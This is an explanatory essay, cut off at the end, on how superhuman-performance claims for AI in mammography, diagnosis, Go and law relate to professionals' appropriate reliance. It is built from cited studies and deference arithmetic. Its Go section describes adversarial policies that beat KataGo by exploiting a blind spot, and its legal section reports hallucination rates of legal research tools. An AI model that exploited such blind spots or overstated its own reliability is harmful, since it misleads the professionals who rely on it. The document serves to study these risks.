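# How claims of superhuman AI performance affect professionals' willingness to contest outputs

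## What is a claim of superhuman performance, and when is it a mistake to defer to the system?

A superhuman claim is a statement that an AI system outperforms people, or experts, on some task or test. Developers have made such claims about games, medicine and law, usually based on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The system has to beat the human baseline, which is the score of the people in the comparison under the conditions in which they were tested. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals use these systems as advisers but remain responsible for the decision. A professional who has heard that the system beats experts may be less willing to argue with it. Whether that is a mistake depends on how often the system is right in that professional's own work, which the claim does not cover.

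In British breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and a panel settles the cases on which they disagree. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system on the records of 115,973 women and compared it with the first human reader. The system flagged 54.1% of the cancers, and the reader flagged 43.7%. (Both figures look low because they count cancers that were found up to 39 months later.) Among women without cancer, the system correctly cleared 94.3% and the reader 95.2%. Suppose a radiologist in one of these screening services knows this result. She reads a mammogram as normal, but the system flags it. Should she defer to the system?

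The published result is an average over many thousands of women, but a radiologist has one image in front of her. The average also doesn't reliably hold in new settings. In 2023 Kelly and colleagues ran the same system silently, without affecting anyone's care, at 12 sites in London. At first it flagged 11.3% of women in one service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 6.5% on the older records. The first readers in those services recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still ranked suspicious images above others as well as before, but the team had set the threshold for a flag on data from 2016. The new images differed, so the team had to reset the threshold after about two weeks. Until then, a flag was weaker evidence of cancer than a radiologist would think from the headline comparison.

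A professional deciding whether to defer needs to know the system's local reliability, meaning how often it is right on the cases she handles. Whether an output is right depends on the decision it informs. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, a system set to find the same share of cancers as the average human reader correctly cleared 87.9% of healthy breasts, compared with 79.2% for the reader. But in five cancerous breasts, its score for the whole breast disagreed with its scores for individual lesions, and it failed to locate four of the eight tumours. Flagging those breasts was correct for deciding whether to recall the women, but it did not help a radiologist decide where to biopsy the four missed tumours.

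### Accepting and contesting an output

Contesting an output means questioning, checking, overriding or escalating it. The radiologist could look again at the area the system marked, pull up the woman's earlier images, stand by her own reading, or send the case to the panel. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite available evidence against it. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm when nothing in the image counts against it has therefore relied on a wrong output without showing automation bias.

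A professional's expectations of the system come partly from what people tell her and partly from what she sees. Stated accuracy is the share of correct outputs that users are told to expect, and observed accuracy is the share they see for themselves. Capability framing is everything users hear about how good a system is, including any stated accuracy, but not the system's outputs. For example, "It beats radiologists" is capability framing without a stated accuracy. Observed accuracy is often the better guide, but in screening a missed cancer may surface only years later, so a radiologist's experience can make both the system and her own judgment seem more accurate than they are.

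A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error that a professional encounters separately. The false discovery rate is the share of a system's positive findings that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of its negative findings that are wrong. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial fracture detector on 107 X-ray examinations of children with osteogenesis imperfecta (brittle bone disease), a group the maker had not specifically trained it for. The tool was right in 74.8% of examinations. It reported a fracture in 74 examinations and was wrong in 18 of them, a false discovery rate of 24%. It reported no fracture in the other 33 and was wrong in nine, a false omission rate of 27%. A doctor whose report shows no fracture needs the false omission rate,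 which the overall accuracy does not provide.

### Why agreement does not reveal overreliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and collected the measures those experiments used. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions in which the user's answer matches the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the system's answer. Experimenters can compute the switch fraction only if they record the user's answer before showing the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments used this kind of procedure.

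Agreement alone cannot show overreliance. If a system is right in 90 of 100 yes/no cases, two doctors could each agree with it in 90 cases but differ in accuracy. One might override exactly the ten wrong outputs and be right in all 100 cases. The other might accept all ten wrong outputs, override ten right ones, and be right in only 80. Much agreement would also occur without the system's influence, because two competent judges of the same image will often reach the same answer on their own.

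The switch fraction removes that coincidental agreement, but it still counts a switch to a right answer and a switch to a wrong one as the same event. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore introduced a pair of rates. Relative AI reliance looks at cases where the user began wrong and the advice was right, and gives the share in which the user moved to the right answer. Relative self-reliance looks at cases where the user began right and the advice was wrong, and gives the share in which the user held firm. A person who follows everything scores 100% on the former and zero on the latter. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis prints relative self-reliance as a fraction with the same expression above and below the line, which would make it 100% for everybody. The definition in their main text is the sound one.)

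### Who is right when the two disagree

The radiologist has to decide whether to defer only when she and the system disagree, so the system's average accuracy in those cases is what matters to her. She is right in 80% of all cases and the system in 90%. This example assumes a yes/no judgement and, for now, independent errors, meaning that the system is no more likely to fail on the cases she gets wrong than on the rest. They disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. The system alone is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and she alone is right in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. They therefore disagree in 26% of cases, and the system is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69%.

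If the system's local reliability were 70% because her patients differ from those in the benchmark, and everything else stayed the same, the system alone would be right in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of cases and she alone in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%. They would disagree more often, in 38% of cases, and the system would be right in only 37% of those. If she deferred each time because she had heard that it beats radiologists, she would usually replace a right answer with a wrong one.

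| System's accuracy on her cases | Only the system right | Only the professional right | Cases in disagreement | System right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 8% | 26% | 69% |
| 80% | 16% | 16% | 32% | 50% |
| 70% | 14% | 24% | 38% | 37% |

Suppose the professional's accuracy on her cases is *h* and the system's accuracy on the same cases is *s*. The system alone is right in *s*(1 − *h*) of cases, and the professional alone is right in *h*(1 − *s*). The difference is *s* − *h*, which is zero when they are equally accurate. Otherwise, whichever is more accurate is right more often when they disagree.

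Even the 90% system is wrong in 31% of the disagreements, about three times its ordinary error rate. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to check again whenever checking takes little effort, whichever party is better on average. That effort varies greatly by task. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of a system that declares a maze solvable and draws the path, which anyone can trace to catch a mistake in seconds. The usual explanations in medical tasks, such as a list of the features that weighed most in the result, don't allow such a check, so the doctor has to work through the case again from the beginning.

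Results from Singapore fit the arithmetic fairly well. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* grouped one system's disagreements with readers by the reader's grade. By its counts, the system was right in 55% of disagreements with consultants, 63% with senior residents and 67% with junior residents. The same output therefore deserves more weight from a trainee than from a consultant, and a general statement that the system "beats radiologists" does not convey this difference.

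The direction of the disagreement mattered even more. When the system flagged a mammogram that a consultant had passed, it was right in 157 of 236 readings, or 67%. When it passed a mammogram that a consultant had flagged, it was right in 17 of 83, about 20%. A consultant in that study would have done well to take the system's flags seriously, but to stick with their own judgment when it passed a mammogram they had flagged. These percentages depend on how many cancers were in the test set. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, many more of the system's flags would be false.

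### Shared errors and private knowledge

The assumption that errors are independent is often false, since a faint tumour is hard for everybody to spot. Suppose that the radiologist at 80% and the system at 90% are both wrong in 5% of cases, where independence would predict 2%. The system alone is then right in 15% of cases and the radiologist alone in 5%, so the system is right in 75% of their disagreements. If the system's accuracy is 70% and both are wrong in 15% of cases, where independence would predict 6%, the system is right in 25% of disagreements instead of 37%. The tipping point stays the same because shared errors reduce the number of cases that each party alone gets right by the same amount. Correlated errors make disagreements rarer and increase the share in which the more accurate party is right. They also make agreement less reassuring. In the first example, the two agree in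 80 out of every 100 cases and are wrong in 5 of those, compared with 2 out of 74 under independence.

The effect appears in data on women who had already survived one breast cancer. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* examined 454 new cancers in the opposite breast. The AI system and the radiologists both found 205 of them on the mammogram, the system alone found 66, the radiologists alone found 38, and both missed 145. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 85, and the system would have been right in 56% of the disagreements rather than 63%. The overlap in missed tumours is therefore large, but the comparison doesn't measure false alarms because every woman in it had cancer.

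Information that only the professional has can make it a mistake to defer to the system in a particular case, which correlation between their errors cannot do. Suppose the radiologist's 80% accuracy is an average. In half of her cases, she has earlier images or an informative medical history and is right 95% of the time. In the other half, she is right 65% of the time. The system has none of this information and is right 90% of the time in both halves. If errors are independent within each half, the system is right in 83% of the disagreements where she is unsure and only 32% of those where she is sure. If she keeps her own judgment in the well-informed half and defers in the other, she is right 92.5% of the time, which is better than either alone. Researchers call this complementary performance, and it is the usual argument for keeping a person in the process.

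Knowing where a system tends to fail can serve the same purpose. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it fails there. Radiologists may be able to do something similar. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, the cancers that AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that human readers missed. So a radiologist who sees a small suspicious spot that the system didn't flag has some reason to trust her own judgment, although the study is based on only 26 cancers.

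All of this holds only if the private knowledge is real. If the radiologist is no more accurate when she feels sure, the 90% system is right in 69% of the disagreements in each half. Professionals probably overrate their certainty at least some of the time, and a superhuman claim might then do some good by making them doubt it.

### Which outputs the professional overrides

How often a professional overrides a system doesn't show whether she is being independent or submissive, because the number of overrides determines only a range of possible results. Suppose a system is right in 66.7% of yes/no cases and a professional accepts 90% of its outputs, overriding ten in every hundred. Each override of a wrong output adds one correct decision, and each override of a right output removes one. Her accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 56.7%, if all ten overridden outputs were right, to 76.7%,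 if all ten were wrong. If she picks the ten at random, she can expect 63.3%, which is worse than accepting every output.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result, and its formula gives the same range. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), instead gives 43.3% to 77.7% for the same two inputs. That must be an error, since ten overrides in a hundred cannot lower accuracy by 23 points or raise it by 11.

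A professional's accuracy can fall anywhere from the system's accuracy minus her override rate to the system's accuracy plus her override rate, as long as she overrides no more outputs than the system gets wrong. Beyond that point, some overrides must hit correct outputs, and her highest possible accuracy falls. Once her override rate exceeds twice the system's error rate, she will do worse than the system alone, however well she chooses. That limit is 60 overrides per hundred outputs for a system that is 70% accurate, and 20 for one that is 90% accurate. A true claim of high performance is therefore useful to a professional who usually overrides a third of outputs, because that rate would make her less accurate than a 90% system alone.

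The fracture study shows that professionals can benefit from using a tool selectively even when it is less accurate than they are. Reading alone, Pauling and colleagues' radiologists were right in 83.4% of examinations, and always deferring to the tool would have lowered that to 74.8%, the tool's own accuracy. If errors were independent, the tool would have been right in only 37% of disagreements. With the tool's output beside them, the radiologists reached 90.7%. When they changed their verdict on an image, about three quarters of the changes were towards the tool's answer, and 83% of those changes were correct. Some of the gain may have come from a second look at the images, because the assisted reading always came after the unassisted one.

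*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often a person follows a system from which cases they follow it in. It defines reliance as the probability that the person ends with the system's answer when the two disagree, and compares this with the rate for an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. Reliance loss is the loss from following too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the loss from following in the wrong cases. The radiologist in the earlier example, who is well informed in half her cases, does best by switching to the system's answer in 73% of disagreements, namely all those where she is unsure. This brings her accuracy to 92.5%. A colleague with the same information who switches at the same rate, but picks the cases at random, reaches only 87.3%, which is worse than the 90% from always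 following the system. Urging the colleague to defer more or less often would not address the problem, which is the choice of cases.

### When deference is unwarranted

By the most common standard in this research, people rely on AI appropriately when they accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. *In Search of Verifiability* calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues against it. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, an AI system is right 99.999% of the time, and the person, unsure of the answer, accepts an output that turns out to be wrong. This is a failure by the outcome standard, although hardly anyone would advise the person to do otherwise next time. Under the alternative, strategy-graded reliance, accepting the output is appropriate if the system could be expected to do better than the person, given what the person could have known at the time.

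The second standard is the one to use for unwarranted deference, which means following a system more than its local reliability justifies. To apply it one needs the system's accuracy and the professional's accuracy on the same local cases, some account of what the professional knows that the system does not, and the switch fraction. One also needs the costs. The tipping point at equal accuracy assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad, whereas a missed cancer is worse than a needless recall, and for this reason Guo and colleagues score decisions by their payoff and not by a count of errors. (They use the word "over-reliance" for switching more often than the rational decision-maker would, which is close to unwarranted deference and differs from overreliance in the sense of accepting one wrong output.)

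By this test, greater deference after a superhuman claim can be right. The radiologist at 80%, for example, might think the system is mediocre and always keep her own answer. If she is then told, truthfully, that it is right in 90% of cases like hers, and she has nothing else to go on, she should follow it in every disagreement. Her accuracy will rise by ten percentage points, even though the number of wrong outputs she accepts will rise from 2 to 10 in every hundred cases. An experimenter who counted only those wrong outputs would report that the claim had made her worse, and would miss the 18 right outputs in every hundred cases that she used to reject.

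She loses ten points from the same change of habit if the system's local reliability is 70%, and local reliability can be far from benchmark results. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a study of a system in routine use, the system's outputs differed in some respect from the radiologists' reports in 546 of 650 scans. A chest radiologist who reviewed those scans sided with the original report in all but two. One radiologist's opinion is weaker evidence than a biopsy, and a reviewer may favour colleagues from the same profession. But if the review is even roughly right, a doctor there who deferred to the system because of its reputation would almost always have made a mistake.

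Most experiments only partly answer whether superhuman claims push deference beyond what local reliability warrants. An experiment that plants wrong outputs and counts how many people accept them measures overreliance, but it cannot show that a claim caused it unless some participants heard the claim and others did not. An experiment that varies the claim can show that it changes behaviour, but whether the change is excessive depends on how well the system performed on those cases. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, who mostly lack the private knowledge that gives a professional grounds to contest an output.

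## What have superhuman results in games, medicine and law measured?

The clearest superhuman results come from the board game Go, because every game ends with a winner and nobody has to grade the moves. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, four games to one. KataGo, a free program that many players now study with, is stronger than any human when it has time to search ahead. These results measure average strength, or how often a program wins against opponents who are trying to play good Go.

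Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarding it only for wins. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it lost to human amateurs. Its main strategy was to let KataGo form a large ring of connected stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help during play.

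Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-built examples of the attack, training it in repeated rounds against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won between 78% and 91% of their games, mostly with variants of the ring.

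KataGo remains far stronger than any human in ordinary play, and someone reviewing an ordinary game should accept its evaluation almost every time. But a much weaker player has good reason to override it in a position with a large, half-surrounded ring of stones. Strong average performance doesn't rule out positions where the program fails. The attackers searched for these positions, whereas patients don't search for a system's weaknesses, so the Go results can't be used to estimate how often similar failures occur in professional work.

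### One language model on six tests of medical reasoning

A team led from Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston compared doctors with o1-preview, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2024. The team's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". The journal Science published the study in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, without the word "superhuman" in its title, abstract or conclusions. The scores barely changed between the two versions. The table gives the journal's figures for four of the six experiments.

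| Task | Cases | Doctors compared | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next steps in a patient's care (median score) | 5 written cases | Doctors with their usual references | 89% | 34% |
| Diagnosing cases that were never made public (median score) | 6 written cases | Doctors with their usual references | 97% | 74% |
| Explaining a diagnosis in writing (perfect scores) | 20 virtual patients, in four stages | Fully qualified hospital doctors | 78 of 80 | 28 of 80 |
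| Diagnosing on arrival in the emergency room | 76 real patients | Two hospital internists | 67% | 55% and 50% |
| Diagnosing the same patients on admission to a ward | 76 real patients | The same two internists | 82% | 79% and 70% |

In the other two experiments, the model worked on published diagnostic puzzles and estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test. It included the right diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses for 78% of 143 puzzles and put it first in 52%. Its probability estimates were about as good as those of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

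The preprint's phrase "in every experiment" overstated its results. On the six unpublished cases, the model's estimated lead over doctors using ordinary references was 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 41. In its first assessment of virtual patients, the model listed a median of 92% of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which are dangerous conditions that a doctor has to consider even when they are unlikely. That was not significantly more than the doctors listed. The journal article includes both results among its limitations, but its abstract still reports that the model outperformed the doctors in all experiments.

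The widest gap, 89% against 34%, comes from only five cases, and the scoring probably explains part of it. A letter to Science, which allenlimd reprinted in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, describes the scoring guide. One question about a patient with unexplained weight loss offers 19 points across 22 items. An answer gains a little for each item it mentions and never loses points. Suggesting an abdominal scan earns as much as asking whether the patient can afford food. An answer that lists everything therefore scores better than a short answer with the right three tests, though a patient would much prefer the short one. The letter also cites a plan that graders rated "helpful" for one of the published puzzles. The model had proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation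 of the bowel.

Most of the doctors' scores also came from earlier studies, some done years before, that used the same cases but different graders. Differences in the graders' strictness or the doctors' effort could therefore have widened or narrowed the gap.

The emergency room experiment avoids both problems and is the best evidence in the study. The model and two internists read the same records at three points in each patient's stay, and each could list no more than five diagnoses, so a long list was no advantage. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and they could almost never tell. (The letter treats the scores as the share of cases with the right diagnosis in first place. They are the share in which the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close.)

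When the patients arrived, their records held little more than a nurse's note and vital signs. At that stage the model succeeded with 51 of the 76 patients, and the two internists with 42 and 38. By admission, the model led the better internist by only two patients. A doctor who knew only the headline might defer to the model as much at admission as on arrival, although the case for deferring is much weaker by then.

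The experiment used only text, so nobody examined a patient or saw a scan. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. A press release still said that AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, called that too optimistic, because the task was to write a list of possible diagnoses. Newer models would very likely score higher on the same cases, but their scores still wouldn't measure how well they make emergency room decisions.

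### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

Doctors usually have to gather the information they need, whereas most written tests provide it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, introduced SDBench, a benchmark that includes gathering information. It turned 304 case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine into encounters that unfold in stages. The doctor or system under test starts with a short summary, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case report and makes up realistic results for tests the report doesn't cover. Another program grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The benchmark also adds up what the tests would cost.

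Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator has a language model play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge one another and weigh the price of each test. This raised the accuracy of ordinary models by an average of 11 percentage points. In 2025 Microsoft reported that the orchestrator was four times as accurate as experienced physicians, who averaged 20% accuracy according to Medical Economics. The physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools.

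Doctors would normally consult references about a baffling patient, and the version published in Science in October 2026 also tested them with references. In that version, the orchestrator solved 83% of the cases. 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), reports that doctors solved 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and internet search. References thus narrowed the gap from 61 to 47 percentage points and cut the system's advantage from nearly fourfold to a little over twofold. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) used the comparison with doctors who had references and described the tool as "more than twice as accurate".

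The 47-point gap between the system and doctors with a library at hand is a real achievement, and the remaining restrictions alone can't explain it. But the doctors were generalists. Hospitals send cases like these to specialists or to several departments together, as 박 notes, citing the technology site TechCrunch. The benchmark therefore gives a general practitioner reason to take the system's suggestion seriously in a puzzling case, but gives a specialist much less reason to do so in her own field, because no specialist teams took part.

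### The bar exam and legal work

The best-known result in law, now mostly of historical interest, is GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing exam that most American states use. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it reported a score of 298 out of 400 and placed the model around the top 10% of test takers. That score passes comfortably in every state that uses the exam, but the percentile depends on which test takers the model is compared with.

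Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the top-10% figure to a comparison with February candidates. Many of them had failed the previous July, and they score lower than July candidates. Among July candidates, GPT-4's score of 298 was below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was at the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, the model was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. A law firm should care most about the comparison with people who passed, since its lawyers all did. A partner who had heard "top 10%" would have thought the model better than nearly all her colleagues, but on this exam it was about average among them and weak on the essays, the part most like legal writing.

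Martínez also questioned the essay score itself, because the graders had not followed the official procedure. He did reproduce the score on the multiple-choice section, where the model did best.

Later comparisons have used tasks closer to a lawyer's work. The *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025 by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, compared several legal products with lawyers on seven kinds of task. The best product scored about 95% at answering questions about a document, compared with 70% for the lawyers. The lawyers did better at marking up changes to a contract, scoring about 80% to the best product's 65%. In October 2025 the company published a second comparison, using around 200 questions on American legal research. The AI products, including ordinary ChatGPT, scored between 74% and 78%. The lawyers, who could use their normal research tools but no generative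 AI, scored 69%.

A lead of five to nine points on legal research is modest, and the products have improved since. The contract result is more useful to a lawyer deciding when to object, because the same kind of product was far ahead of lawyers on one task and well behind on another that they often do the same afternoon. A claim that AI "beats lawyers" would lead her to defer too little on the first task or too much on the second.

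### From the test to a professional's own cases

Test designers need cases with a known answer, which by itself makes their cases unusual. The New England Journal publishes a case because it is instructive and was eventually solved. If one in a hundred of a general practitioner's patients resembles such a case, an accuracy of 83% on these cases measures the system's reliability for only 1% of her patients. The benchmark would not reveal poor performance on the other 99%. A test made up entirely of rare diseases can't measure how often the system wrongly diagnoses one in someone with, for example, a cold, which is what the practitioner would most need to know when the system disagrees with her about an apparently ordinary patient.

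Selection also affects how a case reads. Brodeur and colleagues warn that clinicians had tidied up many of the cases in existing medical benchmarks, including several of their own, and that models may do worse on messy hospital records. The model still did well on their emergency room cases, which came straight from the records, so the warning is less worrying for that hospital.

The human baseline raises a separate problem. Researchers often take away a doctor's references or colleagues to compare one person with one machine. This is a reasonable way to study ability, but a professional deciding whether to override an output can look things up, telephone a specialist or wait a day for a blood test. Her realistic alternative to accepting the output is the answer she would reach with that help. The orchestrator study shows that even a search engine can raise a doctor's accuracy by more than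 half.

Even a fair comparison may not hold for other patients. Microsoft's team also tested the orchestrator on records of patients admitted through American emergency departments. 박 reports that it was right in 80% of these cases and doctors in 47%. The system's accuracy was almost the same as on the journal puzzles, which is good evidence that its ability isn't confined to them. But it led doctors by 33 percentage points, compared with 47 on the journal puzzles, so the case for deferring to it was weaker.

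An average over a new group can also hide poor results for some of its members. Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that the Boston emergency room study did not analyze the patients for whom the model failed. The model's errors might be spread evenly, or they might fall mostly on elderly patients or those who don't speak English. The team could hardly have found out with only 76 patients. A change of equipment or patients can also alter a system's outputs before anyone notices, as shown by the recalibration that the London breast-screening services needed.

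### When a professional uses the system

Nearly all the scores so far measure a system working alone, but in a hospital or law firm a person reads the output and decides what to do with it. The person and the system together can do better than either would separately, as in the study of fracture detection in children, or worse than the system alone.

Brodeur and colleagues reproduce results from two earlier experiments in which doctors had access to GPT-4. On five cases about next steps in care, doctors scored 34% with their usual references and 41% when they also had GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%. Xing took this to suggest that doctors may unconsciously defer to the model. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, however, doctors scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Had they deferred to the model, they would have gained about 18 points instead of two.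 Doctors seem to have followed GPT-4 in the first experiment and mostly ignored it in the second, but this is uncertain because we can't tell from average scores how often they switched to the model's answer.

How doctors and the system work together may explain some of the difference. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with theirs and commented on the differences. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the system's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those with ordinary resources. The system alone scored 90%. Clinicians using this version came much closer to the system's score than doctors given only access to a chatbot had.

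The 2026 ALLIANCE trial, by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, tested Prof. Valmed, software that already had the European certificate that allows its sale for medical use. In the trial, 82 doctors in Germany and Norway diagnosed three patients with rare rheumatic diseases described in published case reports, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). Half the doctors had the software. The other half could use any resource except language models, according to the trial's registry entry on Veeva.

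Doctors with the software took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for those with ordinary resources, but they were no more accurate. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 22.2% of cases before they consulted the software and 33.3% afterwards. With ordinary resources, the share rose from 23.3% to 35.0%. The software alone was right in 33.3% of cases.

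The doctors in the other group made the same improvement by looking things up, so comparing the software only with doctors' first impressions (33% against 22%) would have overstated its benefit. Its actual benefit was saving nearly two minutes per case, which a busy clinic may well value.

The researchers also reported that overreliance on the software was substantial and underreliance uncommon. This exploratory analysis is evidence that doctors followed wrong advice, but it doesn't show the effect of a claim about the software, because the trial did not vary what doctors heard about it. Following the software was not obviously a mistake, since it was more accurate on these cases than the doctors' first impressions. A doctor with no time to look anything up would have done better, on average, to prefer its answer to her own. But an ordinary search worked just as well, so a doctor with two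 minutes to spare had no such reason to prefer the software.

The trial used only three cases, and only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists. The software also got two thirds of the diagnoses wrong, so we can't predict from this trial what happens when doctors use a system that is right 83% of the time. The user's skill may matter as well. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in a trial with medical students: they became more accurate with a language model but took longer. Students have more to gain from advice than qualified doctors do, and perhaps they also spent more time reading it.

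Confidence also rose in ALLIANCE, and by more than accuracy did. Before using the software, doctors gave their diagnoses an average probability of 39% and were right in 22% of cases. Afterwards they gave 57% and were right in 33%, so their overconfidence grew from 17 percentage points to 24. The same happened in the group with ordinary resources, so the increase was not specific to the software. Doctors with the software, however, reached their more confident answers in half the time. About two thirds of them called the software trustworthy, but only 36% found it easy to correct mistakes when using it.

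## How do sellers present performance, and what have regulators challenged?

A doctor or lawyer may first see an AI system's test result in an advertisement or headline. The advertisement or headline may leave out which task the test covered, which people the system was compared with, how often the system was wrong, or which version the testers used. Each omission can make the result seem more relevant to the reader's work than it is.

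In 2023 and 2024, Workado, an Arizona company, advertised a tool that it said could tell human writing from AI writing with 98.3% accuracy, without saying that the figure came from tests on academic text. In its 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, traced the figure to students in Norway who had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, but never tested it on such text. The students had tested the model on non-academic text, where its best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. They had posted these results online too.

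The complaint's comparison of the tool to a coin toss is too harsh. If the students used equal numbers of human and AI passages, and both figures come from the same run, the model wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. About 7% of its flags would then be wrong, compared with a third of its all-clears. An editor would have had good reason to take a flag seriously but little reason to trust an all-clear. The FTC obscured this difference in a press release by giving 53% as the tool's accuracy, when it was the share of AI-written text the model caught.

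Thomson Reuters, which sells the legal assistant CoCounsel, generalised more mildly. Its sales page, *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work*, presents the first Vals comparison of AI products with lawyers as a clear view of "AI accuracy in real-world legal work". That study covered seven tasks and left traditional legal research for a later report, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes. The lawyers also did better than the products on some tasks, such as marking up a contract.

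Headlines about the second Vals comparison, such as LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), presented results from a small group of lawyers as if they applied to the whole profession. The lawyers came from one American firm, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Microsoft's claim to beat "experienced physicians" had a similar weakness, because the physicians it tested were all generalists.

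Vendors also influence which scores buyers see. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reported that LexisNexis withdrew its product from the first Vals comparison. At least one major vendor took part in the second and then kept its results private. The published scores are therefore probably higher than a full set would have been.

A result for one version may not hold for another. Workado's advertisements named GPT-4, Claude and Bard as well as ChatGPT, although the students had trained their model only on ChatGPT's writing. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT in which the rate of false citations did not fall steadily. GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024, so a buyer can't assume that a new version will score at least as well as an old one.

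### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements, including citations of court cases that don't exist. In 2023 and 2024 the big legal publishers told lawyers their new products had largely solved this problem. The products used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a database and writes its answer from the documents it finds. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said the method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

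*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) found that the companies had offered no clear evidence for such claims. The team, based mostly at Stanford, put 202 legal questions to three products and graded the answers by hand. They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't select questions the products got wrong. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the product refused to answer or gave no source.

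| Product | When tested | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | March–April 2024 | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | March–April 2024 | 20% | 17% | 62% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | May 2024 | 42% | 33% | 25% |

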